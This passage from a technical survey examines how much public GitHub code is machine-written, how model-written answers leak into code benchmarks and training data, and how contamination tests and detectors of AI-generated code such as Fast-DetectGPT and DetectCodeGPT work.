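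A correctly matched signature doesn't prove that a model wrote the whole commit. Of 146 correct matches, 139 were on commits that were mainly the agent's work, and seven were on commits that a person had written with some help from the agent. Khosravani and Mockus suggest reading matched commits as "agent-touched", which allows for mixed authorship.

How developers merge their work can erase the traces altogether. Many projects "squash" a pull request when they accept it, which combines all its commits into one and drops the agent's name. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 model, works mostly through pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census with AIDev, a separate collection of pull requests by agents from December 2024 to July 2025:

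| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Counting only commits makes Codex look almost unused, and counting only pull requests does the same for Claude Code. The choice of record also affects what agents seem to do. Devin, which uses both, mostly added features in its pull requests and mostly fixed bugs in its direct commits.

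Configuration files reveal more users but give little indication of how much they use the tool. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects contained settings for Claude, and 63.6% of these also had at least one commit with a Claude trace. Developers on the remaining projects may have used Claude without leaving a trace in their commits, or may have added the settings file and never used Claude.

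### What developers write in comments

Some programmers note in a comment that a model wrote the code below. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, searched Python and JavaScript files for such notes. They combined 16 names of models and tools with verbs such as "generated" and "suggested" to make 480 search phrases. After removing matches outside comments or outside the period from December 2022 to March 2026, they had 35,361 comments from about 13,000 repositories.

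*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covered more programming languages and filtered more strictly. The team's searches, which ran to the end of 2025, returned 44,616 files. Many mentioned a model but contained no machine-written code, for example because the program called a model. The team filtered these out with a set of rules, then a language model, and finally manual labelling, leaving 19,816 files from 12,749 commits.

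They also worked out which part of each file a comment referred to, since a note above one function doesn't show how the others were written. They checked 100 of the selected functions by hand and found that the comments did describe 87 of them as machine-written. For whole files, the figure was 98 out of 100.

These are small numbers for a site the size of GitHub, and the counts in both studies can't be converted into a percentage because most people who use a model don't mention it in a comment, and nobody knows what fraction do. GitHub's search also returns at most 1,000 files per query, so searches for the most common phrases, such as "generated by ChatGPT", are the most likely to have missed files. The counts are lower bounds, apart from a few false matches, such as a "written by Claude" comment in Al Mujahid and colleagues' sample that was left by a man named Claude.

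Comments are more useful for learning what kind of help developers got. Al Mujahid and colleagues read a sample of 500, of which 362 concerned writing new code. The share about writing code fell over the following years, while explanations and design advice became more common. Comments cover only the cases that developers chose to mention, and someone who lets an agent write most of a project has little reason to label every function. The decline therefore doesn't show that models were writing less code.

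The same study found 12,996 later commits that changed the declared code, often to tidy it, extend it or fix bugs. Code that began as a model's answer can therefore have mixed authorship within a few commits, with the original comment still above it.

### Growth since 2024

Daniotti and colleagues' data end before coding agents came into wide use. Later evidence comes mainly from traces and GitHub's own records, and all of it suggests that machine-written code has increased.

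Khosravani and Mockus found about 75,000 attributed commits in December 2024 and more than 320,000 a month at the peak. They date that peak to mid-2025 in one passage and to between December 2025 and March 2026 in another, so the timing of the growth is less certain than the growth itself. Part of the growth occurs because the index covers more repositories in each snapshot. However, their April 2026 total leaves out Copilot's autonomous agent, which had made more commits than any other agent in the previous snapshot.

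A share is less sensitive than a count to the size of the index. Among the 315,426 projects with at least one attributed commit in the latest snapshot, the attributed share of non-bot activity rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The share would be lower across all public projects, because this group excludes projects with no attributed commits.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of their pull requests contained traceable AI use. The study calls this a minimum, and a great deal of use probably leaves no trace, since people who build AI systems are likely to use them more than most programmers. Regular contributors were also submitting more code than in early 2024, with a median increase of 183%.

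GitHub's own figures are much higher. Its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), announced record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of commits) as developers adopted agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September 2026. September's count was 110 million, about six times March's.

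These numbers imply that agents drafted about 18 million of the roughly 108 million pull requests in March. A pull request normally contains at least one commit, yet the April 2026 snapshot of World of Code contains fewer than 1.8 million attributed commits in total. GitHub's figure may include private repositories, which World of Code can't index, and World of Code is slow to add recent commits. But a gap this large also suggests that public traces show only a small part of what agents do.

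The GitHub figures don't show that people are writing less code, either. If 110 million was at least 40% of September's pull requests, the total was at most 275 million, and up to 165 million did not start with an agent, compared with about 90 million in March. The number of pull requests started without an agent may therefore have grown too, though some of them surely contain code from a chatbot.

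Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports 7.4 billion commits a month, six times as many as a year earlier. The figure covers all commits, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from agents. If all of it did, agents would be responsible for five in six commits. Agents may also commit far more often than people do, so the amount of code may not have grown sixfold.

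### A study that found a decline

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Leicester report the opposite trend in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*. They ran an existing detector, DetectCodeGPT, on snapshots of eight well-known projects taken every October from 2021 to 2025, and concluded that the share of code flagged as machine-written had decreased over time.

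The decline was not general. The flagged share fell clearly in four projects, changed little in three and rose in one:

| Project | Flagged in 2021 | Flagged in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Go-github | 82.2% | 69.6% |
| Guava | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Kafka | 41.4% | 25.7% |
| Act | 10.6% | 22.2% |

A real decline in machine-written code can't explain these numbers, because almost none existed in October 2021. Copilot had been available to a limited group for four months, and Guava and Kafka were already years old. Nearly everything the detector flagged in 2021 must have been written by humans. The 82% for Go-github is therefore close to a false positive rate, and Ji and colleagues themselves warn against reading the early figures as evidence of AI use.

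Ji and colleagues also suggest that the cause may be the detector mistaking repetitive human code for machine-written code. Tests, which are often repetitive, made up 62% of the flagged code sampled from Go-github and 68% of that from Pandas. It is less clear why repetition would have this effect. DetectCodeGPT adds spaces and line breaks to a program and measures how much less predictable this makes it to a language model. The method is based on the assumption that machine-written code loses more predictability than human code. Ji and colleagues argue that the changes have only a weak effect on repetitive tests, but under that assumption a weak effect should make the tests look human.

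The detector fits this code badly. With Go-github's 82% as the false positive rate and an assumed true positive rate of 90%, the correction formula gives a prevalence of minus 160% for 2025. That is impossible, so at least one of the rates must be wrong for the 2025 code.

An outdated detector could account for this. Suppose DetectCodeGPT flags only half of what newer models write but still flags 82% of the human code in Go-github. Adding machine-written code would then lower the flagged share, and a fall to 70% would mean that about 39% of the code was machine-written. There is no evidence that the real share was near that. The calculation only shows that a rapid increase in machine-written code could produce the same fall. People adding less repetitive human code than before could also produce it, and the study does not distinguish between the two explanations.

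The fixed threshold is a weaker explanation for the trend. Ji and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold 20% higher, and the flagged share still fell in most projects. With a threshold 20% lower than the original, the detector flagged more than 90% of the code in every project. The size of the estimated share therefore depends almost entirely on the threshold, which has less effect on whether that share rises or falls. But changing the threshold can't correct for a detector that gives the wrong scores to repetitive human code and new machine-written code.

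Eight projects would be too few to establish a trend on GitHub even with a perfect detector. All were active and popular, and each was written mainly in a language that DetectCodeGPT supports. Each snapshot also covered the whole project, so new code was mixed with older code. Daniotti and colleagues counted new and rewritten functions, which reflect a change in habits much sooner. The fall in the Leicester data most plausibly comes from a change in the code being tested, and is not a good reason to doubt the growth that the other studies found.

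### Functions, commits, pull requests and projects

Putting these estimates on one graph would wrongly suggest a collapse, from Daniotti and colleagues' 29% for 2024 to the census's 6.7% for March 2026. The first is the share of functions that a classifier judged to be machine-written, and the second is the share of commits with a visible trace of AI use.

Estimates of machine-written code can differ widely depending on the unit counted. Suppose a student asks an agent for a small application. The agent writes 60 functions over 30 commits and submits them as one pull request. The student rewrites 10 of the functions by hand, then squashes the pull request into a single commit that does not name the agent. The project also contains the agent's configuration file. A perfect classifier would label 50 of the 60 functions, or 83%, as machine-written. A count of commits that name an agent would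 find none, while a count of agent-drafted pull requests would give 100%. A count of projects with agent configuration files would include this one, even if the agent had written only a single line.

Project counts are the hardest to turn into an amount of code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites a GitHub figure of more than 1.1 million public repositories that adopted AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. This figure reflects how widely the tools had spread, but not how much of the code in those repositories they wrote.

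The main percentages also differ in the kind of error to expect:

| Source | What it counts | Share | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | New Python functions by US developers, end of 2024 | 29% | Could be too high or too low |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits in projects with at least one trace, March 2026 | 6.7% | Too low for these projects |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Pull requests in AI projects, second quarter of 2026 | 17% | Too low |
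| EconoTimes, citing GitHub | Pull requests that began with an agent's draft, September 2026 | Over 40% | Could be too high or too low as a share of code |

Traces and comments give lower bounds because code without them may still be machine-written. These bounds are approximate because some matches are false. The classifier's estimate can be too high or too low, depending on its false positive and false negative rates. GitHub's figure misses code that people paste from a chatbot into their own pull requests, but it includes drafts that people later rewrite and may include some that no project accepts.

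None of these percentages can be applied to a contest archive. Contest submissions have no commit messages or configuration files, and dataset builders often strip their comments. Estimating the machine-written share therefore requires a classifier whose error rates have been measured on contest programs. Submissions from before 2021 can be used to measure the false positive rate, at least for the kinds of problems people were solving then. The true positive rate is harder to measure because it requires programs from the models contestants used, including any changes the contestants made before submitting.

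## How model-written answers reach training data, and how the leak is tested for

Machine-written code can leak a benchmark even when it makes up very little of a collection. HumanEval has only 164 short problems, so a single file can hold a model's answers to all of them. A developer who downloads that file among millions of others may train a new model on an old model's answers. Such answers can also enter training data through synthetic data or through prompts that a model's provider keeps. An agent with web access can also find one during a test.

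### Published answers and evaluation logs

Testing a coding model usually produces a file that pairs each benchmark problem with the program the model wrote. Researchers may publish this file on GitHub so that others can check the score. Later, the developer of another model copies a large part of GitHub for training data, because paying people to write new examples is expensive. If the developer's filter for benchmark material misses the file, the new model trains on it.

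In an early account of how code benchmarks leak, Matton and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories in 2024 for the text of HumanEval's problems. They found every problem at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that people had copied the whole dataset. The results show how hard HumanEval is to avoid when collecting code from GitHub, but because they searched only for problem statements, we can't tell how many copies included a model's answer.

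Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue that a project has already fixed, so a human-written fix is public from the start. A team that publishes its agent's results adds a machine-written patch and sometimes a transcript, which records the files the agent opened, the changes it tried and the test results. A model trained on the transcript could learn where the bug is and which repairs fail. There is no good estimate of how often such patches and transcripts enter training data.

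Riddell and colleagues searched parts of two public training collections, The Pile and The Stack, for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They found perfect matches for 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions in The Pile and 18.9% in The Stack. For MBPP, the figures were 3.6% and 20.8%. The matches in The Stack remained even after a text filter had removed material from both benchmarks.

The matching programs in The Pile must be earlier code that happens to be the same as HumanEval's, because The Pile dates from 2020 and HumanEval from July 2021. This isn't very surprising for functions of a few lines. These programs still count as benchmark leakage, because they put the answers in a model's training data, but people almost certainly wrote them. The Stack came out in 2022 and could contain both coincidental matches and copies of the benchmark.

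### Synthetic problems that resemble the benchmark

Developers use synthetic data because a model can write hundreds of thousands of examples cheaply. They typically collect programming tasks, have a model write solutions and tests, and keep the solutions that pass. Some skip the tests if they trust the model. The popular synthetic set evol-instruct has 110,000 tasks with unchecked answers.

Exercises in a model-written training set can resemble benchmark problems for several reasons. The model may have memorised the benchmark problems and reproduce a version of one when asked for a new exercise. A developer may have given it benchmark problems as examples to imitate. The resemblance may also be chance, since there are only so many short, self-contained exercises.

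In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises generated by an OpenAI model. They used GPT-4 to compare these with HumanEval, and it identified reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of the benchmark. One HumanEval problem, for instance, asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and its reference solution uses Python's built-in sum function. CodeAlpaca has the same task under another name, with a loop as the answer. The exercise is so basic that the overlap could easily be a coincidence.

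Training a model on reworded benchmark answers can greatly raise its score. When Yang and colleagues deliberately trained CodeLlama 13B on reworded HumanEval solutions, its pass@1 rose from 36.0% to 81.1%.

Matton and colleagues tested the effect of an existing synthetic set. For comparison they needed problems that no model had seen, so they created LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), a benchmark of 161 tasks. They asked people with contest experience to write problems that a strong in-house model could not solve. The writers could draw on textbooks, but only ones not freely available online. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

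Leading models scored up to 43% lower on LBPP than on HumanEval. This is weak evidence of leakage, because LBPP is harder by design, and a model trained on neither benchmark would also do worse on it. The models' ranking also changed. Mistral Large, for instance, came first of 28 on HumanEval but fifth on LBPP. That could happen without leakage if harder problems lower some models' scores more than others'.

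The team's training experiment is more convincing. They added evol-instruct to the training of one model, Command R Refresh, and its score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP but did not change on LBPP. The experiment compares two versions of a model on the same benchmark, so LBPP's greater difficulty can't by itself explain the gain on HumanEval. If evol-instruct had made the model a better programmer in general, its LBPP score should have risen too. Many HumanEval problems also closely resemble tasks in evol-instruct, while LBPP's problems resemble them less.

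The experiment doesn't fully rule out difficulty as an explanation. Even without a leak, training on simple exercises might help a model with other simple exercises but do little for hard ones. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether evol-instruct contains leaked benchmark problems or merely covers the same small field. They also tested only one model, and 161 problems are too few to rule out a small improvement on LBPP.

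### Test prompts that a provider keeps

Researchers usually test a commercial model through its API, which lets their software send it prompts. The company that runs the model therefore receives the benchmark's problems. It may store the prompts, select some as examples of real use, and have people write or correct answers to them. The company then trains its next model on those examples. It may not recognise them as benchmark problems, especially if the tester changed the wording or layout.

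A benchmark kept off the internet can still leak into training data, because every test through an API sends its problems to the provider. Matton and colleagues argue that this route is plausible but did not measure it. They gave an unnamed commercial system partial HumanEval prompts that left the task unclear, and it returned the benchmark's exact solution. The system had probably seen that solution in training, but the solution could have come from GitHub just as easily as from stored prompts.

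### Answers found online during a test

An agent with web access can search for a contest problem during the test and find the official explanation or someone's accepted solution, even if it never trained on the answer. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), which introduces a newer benchmark of contest problems, calls this "search contamination" and criticises LiveCodeBench for being unable to isolate the effects of such searches.

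Using problems newer than the model's training data does not stop a web-connected agent from finding the answers, because contest sites publish solutions soon after a contest ends. Testers can block web access or test the model before the solutions appear. According to *CP-Agent* (2026), the curators of LiveCodeBench Pro collect problems as soon as possible after each contest. But a web-connected agent tested on the same problems six months later could still find the solutions online.

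An answer found this way is not yet benchmark leakage, because the model did not train on it. But the test transcript now contains the answer, and if someone publishes the transcript or uses it as training data, the next model may learn the answer before its own test.

### Matching text

Tests for leakage require different kinds of access:

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Text matching | The training data |
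| Program-structure similarity | The training data and a tool that can parse its programming languages |
| Embedding similarity | The training data |
| Scores before and after the training date | The model, its training date and the release date of each problem |
| Obfuscated problems | The model and comparable problems that it can't have seen |
| Membership inference | The model's answers, often with their probabilities, and a second model to train |

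Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer leakage from a model's behaviour. Such tests don't show whether a person or a model wrote the leaked answer. Determining that requires a detector of machine-written code.

The most common form of text matching looks for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or symbols. If a training file and a benchmark problem share a long enough run, the developer treats the file as contaminated. Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI used runs of 13 words or symbols for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. A faster method converts each run into a short number called a hash and compares the numbers. A small change to the text normally produces a different hash, so hashing can also miss edited copies.

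These two invented functions show how easily a copy can escape. Both count the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def count_lit(lamps):
    total = 0
    for lamp in lamps:
        if lamp > 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

```python
def f(xs):
    n = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            n += 1
    return n
```

Each function has 24 symbols, counting every name, number, keyword and punctuation mark as one. The functions differ only in the names they use, but the longest run they share is three symbols, such as `= 0 for`, so a search for shared runs of ten symbols would find nothing.

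Text matching can also connect problems that have little in common. Matton and colleagues give the example of "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb". The instructions differ by one word, but the first needs a simple check of the characters and the second needs some knowledge of English.

### Comparing program structure

A program's syntax tree represents how its parts fit together, such as a loop containing a condition that contains an addition. Renaming variables does not change the tree's shape. The two functions above have the same tree apart from their names. Riddell and colleagues compared trees with Dolos, a tool for finding plagiarism in students' code.

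The team estimated that using Dolos to search The Stack's Python files for MBPP solutions alone would take 520,000 processor hours, or about 59 years on one processor. They therefore began with a text comparison based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. For each reference solution, they kept the 500 passages with the most similar text and ran Dolos on those. The final score, out of 100, was the higher of the text score and Dolos's structure score.

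This procedure can miss a copy with very different names, because the copy may not be among the 500 passages that reach Dolos. Structure matching also fails on commented-out code. The Stack contained a nearly identical copy of one MBPP solution, but most of the copy was commented out. Its text score was 91, and its structure score was 0 because comments are not part of a program's structure.

Short programs can also match by chance. One MBPP problem is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and its solution compares the length of the list with the number of distinct items. The Stack has a function that applies the same comparison to a graph. Dolos gave the pair a score of 93, though the two could have been written independently.

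The amount of leakage found also depends on the score that counts as a match. In The Stack, 18.9% of HumanEval solutions had a match scoring 100, 39.6% had one above 90, and 63.4% had one above 80. Lower thresholds catch more altered copies but also more coincidental matches.

Exact matches seem to affect performance. The StarCoderBase models, which trained on The Stack, did better on MBPP problems whose solutions were in that collection than on the others. Models trained on The Pile generally did worse on those problems. This suggests that StarCoderBase benefited from training on the solutions, and that the problems weren't simply easier.

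### Embeddings and a model as judge

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. Testers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The tester must choose how similar two texts have to be to count as a match. A threshold that is too high misses reworded copies, and one that is too low matches unrelated problems.

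Yang and colleagues added a second step. They used embeddings to find the training examples most similar to each benchmark problem, then had GPT-4 judge whether any was a reworded version. To evaluate the methods on HumanEval, they made 200 pairs for each type of rewording, half of them a problem with its reworded copy and half random. The F1 scores were:

| Method | Exact copies | Reworded Python | Translated to C | Translated to JavaScript |
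|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of ten | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama embeddings | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| General text embeddings | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The zeros are partly a product of the method, because Yang and colleagues checked each reworded sample for shared runs and regenerated any that failed. The better scores may also be somewhat inflated, because a random pair is easy to recognise as unrelated. Real training data contains many problems that are similar to a benchmark problem without being copies, and these are harder to judge.

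Using a model as a judge doesn't settle what should count as leakage, either. Yang and colleagues found maths problems in a benchmark's test set that matched training problems except for names and numbers, and left open whether this was contamination. One could ask the same about two coding problems that have different stories but are solved by the same algorithm.

### Scores before and after the training date

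Researchers who can't search a model's training data can use LiveCodeBench's release dates to test for leaks. The benchmark's second version has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, according to *CoSPlay* (2026). If a model's training data ends in December 2023, they can compare its scores on problems from before and after that date. A sharp drop on the later problems suggests that answers to the earlier ones leaked, though the later problems may have been harder.

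Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, found a way to reduce this uncertainty. They gave GPT-4 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. They then related the share of test cases that GPT-4's program passed to the problem's difficulty and its presence on GitHub:

pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × released after the training date

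The multiplication lets each relationship differ before and after September 2021, GPT-4's training date. GPT-4 did better on problems that were more common on GitHub, but only if they came out before that date. Harder problems had lower pass rates in both periods. If GitHub presence only indicated that a problem was easy in some way the difficulty rating missed, its relationship with pass rates would probably continue after the training date.

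The contrast is good evidence of leakage, although newer problems had less time to spread on GitHub, which could make a relationship harder to detect. Published training cutoffs aren't always strict, either. Roberts and colleagues note that GPT-4 trained on a small amount of later data.

Sets of new problems also age. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026), a model report, gives scores on 454 LiveCodeBench problems dated August 2024 to May 2025. Even the newest were about ten months old when the report appeared. A newer model may have trained on solutions to these problems, if only in data its developers added after the main training.

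### New problems that repeat old ones

A problem published after a model's training data ends can still have a solution in that data. Suppose a contest problem from March 2025 needs the same program as a problem from 2016. A date split counts the 2025 problem as unseen for a model whose training data ends in 2024. But if the model trained on a solution to the 2016 problem, it may only need to recall that program.

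Contest problems do repeat in this way. Deng, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPRet*, searched discussions on Codeforces and Luogu for complaints about duplicates. Experienced contestants checked about 5,000 candidate posts and identified around 700 pairs, using three levels of duplication:

- Exact match: an accepted solution to one problem passes the other without changes.
- Near match: someone unfamiliar with the other problem could adapt the solution with minor edits.
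- Method match: the main idea is the same, but details of the code differ.

Deng and colleagues then trained an embedding model to recognise similar problems and applied it to 388 LiveCodeBench problems released after 1 September 2024. They compared each problem's highest similarity to any older problem in their collection with the models' average pass rate on LiveCodeBench. Pass rates rose with similarity. The relationship was strongest for problems of medium difficulty and slight for hard ones. Models solved most easy problems regardless of similarity.

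They also compared OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini at their low, medium and high settings, which allow increasing amounts of computation. The high settings did much better on unfamiliar problems, but the gap almost disappeared on the problems most similar to older ones. We would expect this if weaker settings could rely on familiar solutions.

The correlation does not prove that the models were recalling particular programs. Problems that resemble many earlier ones may use standard techniques, and a human who had practised those techniques would also find them easier. Problems with the same label of easy, medium or hard can still differ in this way. Still, an exact duplicate defeats the purpose of a date split, even if the models did not recall it. A benchmark builder needs to compare new problems with old ones as well as check their dates.

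### Problems made unreadable

If a model can solve a problem when most of the text is unreadable, it has probably recognised the problem. Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, tested this with 20 LeetCode problems from around 2015 and 20 published in March 2025, after the release of all five models tested. They added typing errors, deleted words or cut off the end of the text, in ten steps from mild to extreme.

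At the three most extreme levels, the models solved old problems in 122 of 900 attempts (13.6%) and new problems in none of 900. One old problem was cut to "Given a signed 32-bit integ", and all five models still produced the program, which reverses the digits of a number. Four researchers who looked at samples of the altered coding problems considered them impossible to understand even at much milder levels.

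The models could also mistake a new problem for a well-known one. The team wrote a task that resembled a well-known LeetCode problem, finding the median of two sorted arrays, but asked for a separate median for each of two unsorted arrays. All five models returned code for the LeetCode problem.

A model's failure on an unreadable problem is weak evidence of whether that problem leaked, because models usually failed even the old problems at the extreme levels. The method also works best when a model has memorized the problem statement. If it had trained on a solution without the statement, a few fragments of the statement might not be enough for it to reproduce the solution. With only 20 problems in each group, the experiment shows a clear difference between famous old problems and new ones, but not how well the method would work on an obscure problem that had leaked once.

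### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. A simple version uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Leaked code tends to have low perplexity, but so does ordinary code that follows a common pattern. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines perplexity with other evidence in a method called CGMIA (Code-Generation-specific Membership Inference Attack).

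For CGMIA, Zhao and colleagues first train a stand-in, called a shadow model, on some of a benchmark's problems and answers and hold back an equal number. This gives them examples of how a model behaves after a leak. The shadow model then answers each problem five times. For each answer, they record its perplexity, whether it passes the tests, and two measures of its similarity to the reference solution. They use these measurements, along with embeddings of the generated and reference code, to train a classifier to distinguish problems the shadow model trained on from those it didn't. Finally, they run the suspected model on the benchmark and apply the classifier to its answers to predict which problems it trained on.

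Zhao and colleagues evaluated CGMIA in three settings. Recall here is the share of leaked problems that it found:

| Setting | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small models, simulated leaks | 0.82–0.92 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.89–0.95 |
| StarCoder-3B, simulated leaks | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| StarCoder-7B, 108 known leaks from APPS | 0.59–0.64 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.62–0.65 |

The figures in the top row are averages over eight benchmarks, measured under favourable conditions. The shadow model was the same as the model under test, which an outsider often can't arrange. With a different shadow model, AUC was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. The team also simulated leaks by training the models repeatedly on a small set of benchmark problems, which probably affects them more than a few copies among billions of other files would. None of the four models had more than 3 billion parameters, so the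 results may not apply to much larger commercial models.

Before the StarCoder-3B experiment, the researchers checked the model's original training data for the eight benchmarks and found no sign of them. But their tool compared hashed n-grams, so it would miss reworded copies. Yang and colleagues had used GPT-4 as a judge and found reworded versions of 26 HumanEval problems in a small sample of StarCoder's training data. Some problems the experiment treated as unseen may therefore have already been in the training data in reworded form, which could make CGMIA look less accurate than it was.

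StarCoder-7B provides the most realistic test, because earlier researchers had found 108 APPS problems in its original training data. CGMIA flagged about two thirds of them. The test also included 108 other APPS problems, and the reported precision implies that CGMIA flagged around 40% of those too. Some of these may be undiscovered leaks, but if most are not, CGMIA would be of little use for finding rare leaks. If 5% of a benchmark's problems had leaked, a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 40% would mean that only about 8% of its flags were correct.

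CGMIA also depends on token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, and on similarity to the benchmark's own solution. Zhao and colleagues warn that it may fail if someone rewrites the solution before training. A machine-written answer from an evaluation log could cause the same problem even if nobody was trying to hide the leak, since it can be correct but use a quite different method.

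## How detectors tell machine-written code from human code

A detector turns a program into a score and flags the program if the score passes a threshold. Probability-based detectors score how predictable the code is to a language model. Rewriting-based detectors compare a program with a model's rewrite of it. Stylistic detectors count features such as comments and blank lines. Trained encoders learn from labelled examples of human and machine-written code. They outperform the other types on code that resembles their training data, but many do worse than guessing on other code.

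### Scoring how predictable the code is

A language model writes code one token at a time, usually choosing a token it rates as likely. Its code therefore tends to be more predictable to a language model than a person's code, even if a different model is used to check it. The simplest detectors average the log probabilities a model assigns to a program's tokens and flag programs with high averages. But the average also depends on the task, because a routine loop is predictable whoever wrote it.

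Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, reduced this problem by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same place. They designed the method for prose, but researchers also use it on code. Its score for a text x is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where log p(x) is the sum of the log probabilities of the text's tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same sum for randomly drawn alternatives. The detector works as follows:

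1. A model reads the text once and, at each position, gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. The detector draws 10,000 alternatives for each position from those probabilities, leaving the preceding text unchanged.
3. It calculates μ and σ from the draws, and then d.
4. It flags the text if d is above the threshold.

The score, d, is the number of standard deviations by which the log probability of the actual tokens exceeds the average for the alternatives. If a program has a log probability of −40 and the alternatives average −55 with a standard deviation of 5, d is 3. If the program's log probability were −54, d would be 0.2. Bao and colleagues found that machine-written prose typically scored about 3 and human prose about 0.

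An earlier method, DetectGPT, made about a hundred altered copies of each text and had a model score each copy separately. Fast-DetectGPT needed far fewer model calls and ran about 340 times faster. Fast-DetectGPT could flag 80% of ChatGPT's prose while wrongly flagging 1% of human prose.

These detectors need no training examples, but someone still has to choose the threshold. Ji and colleagues point out that the best threshold varies between datasets and that finding it takes labelled code.

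### Why code is harder than prose

Python's syntax determines much of what appears in a Python program. After `for i in range(n)`, for instance, the next symbol is almost always a colon. If a model gives the colon a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01, the colon adds about 0.05 to the numerator of the Fast-DetectGPT score, whether a person or a model typed it. A choice between two variable names with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 does provide some evidence of who wrote the code, because the likelier name adds about 0.25 and the other subtracts about 0.59.

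Code has many low-entropy positions, where a language model puts nearly all the probability on one token, such as the colon at the end of a Python `for` line. A detector has to rely on the remaining choices, and a short program has few of them. A ten-line contest solution may contain only a handful of names and one or two decisions about how to arrange the loop.

*An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2024) tested whether five detectors built for prose could identify Python, Java and C++ code written by four models. It found all five too unreliable to use in practice.

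### Changing the layout

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Between Lines of Code*, looked for the parts of a program where authors still have a choice. They had the model CodeLlama write the bodies of 10,000 Python functions from GitHub and compared them with the human originals. The model's code was more predictable for every type of token. The gap in average log probability was largest for spaces and line breaks, at 1.61, compared with 1.53 for comments and 0.83 for all tokens together.

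Their detector, DetectCodeGPT, therefore changes only the layout. It makes 50 copies of a program. For each copy it chooses at random between adding spaces at half of the possible places and adding blank lines after half of the lines. A model then ranks the tokens in the original and the copies. A token's rank is its place in the model's list of guesses, so a first guess has rank 1 and a log rank of 0. The score is

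score = average log rank of the altered copies / log rank of the original

Machine-written code should have a higher score because its log rank is lower before the extra spaces are added. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the average log rank was 0.32 for CodeLlama's functions and 0.81 for human ones. If the extra spaces raised both averages by 0.5, dividing the new averages by the original ones would give scores of about 2.6 for CodeLlama's functions and 1.6 for the human ones.

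DetectCodeGPT's AUC averaged 0.83 over 24 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, compared with 0.77 for log rank alone and 0.64 for DetectGPT. A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. For CodeLlama's versions of functions from The Stack, DetectCodeGPT's AUC fell from 0.89 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.67 at 1.0. Someone checking a contest submission doesn't know which model or temperature produced it.

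The experiment that tested DetectCodeGPT used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and samples of at most 128 tokens. In one error, DetectCodeGPT flagged a neatly spaced human function as machine-written. This is a serious weakness for code from large projects, many of which run a formatter that gives everyone's code the same spacing. Formatting can make human code look more regular and can also erase any layout habits a model has.

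### Comparing a program with its rewrite

DetectGPT replaces about 15% of a text's tokens with another model's suggestions and measures how far the text's probability falls. A rewriting-based detector for code has a model rewrite the whole program, then measures how similar the two versions are, for example by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It flags the original as machine-written if the similarity is high, on the assumption that a model will make fewer changes to code that already looks like its own.

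A person might write a function that counts the positive numbers in a list `xs`, using a loop and a counter `n`. A model asked to rewrite it may choose longer names, add a comment and replace the loop with a single expression. If another model had written the function that way, the rewrite might barely change it.

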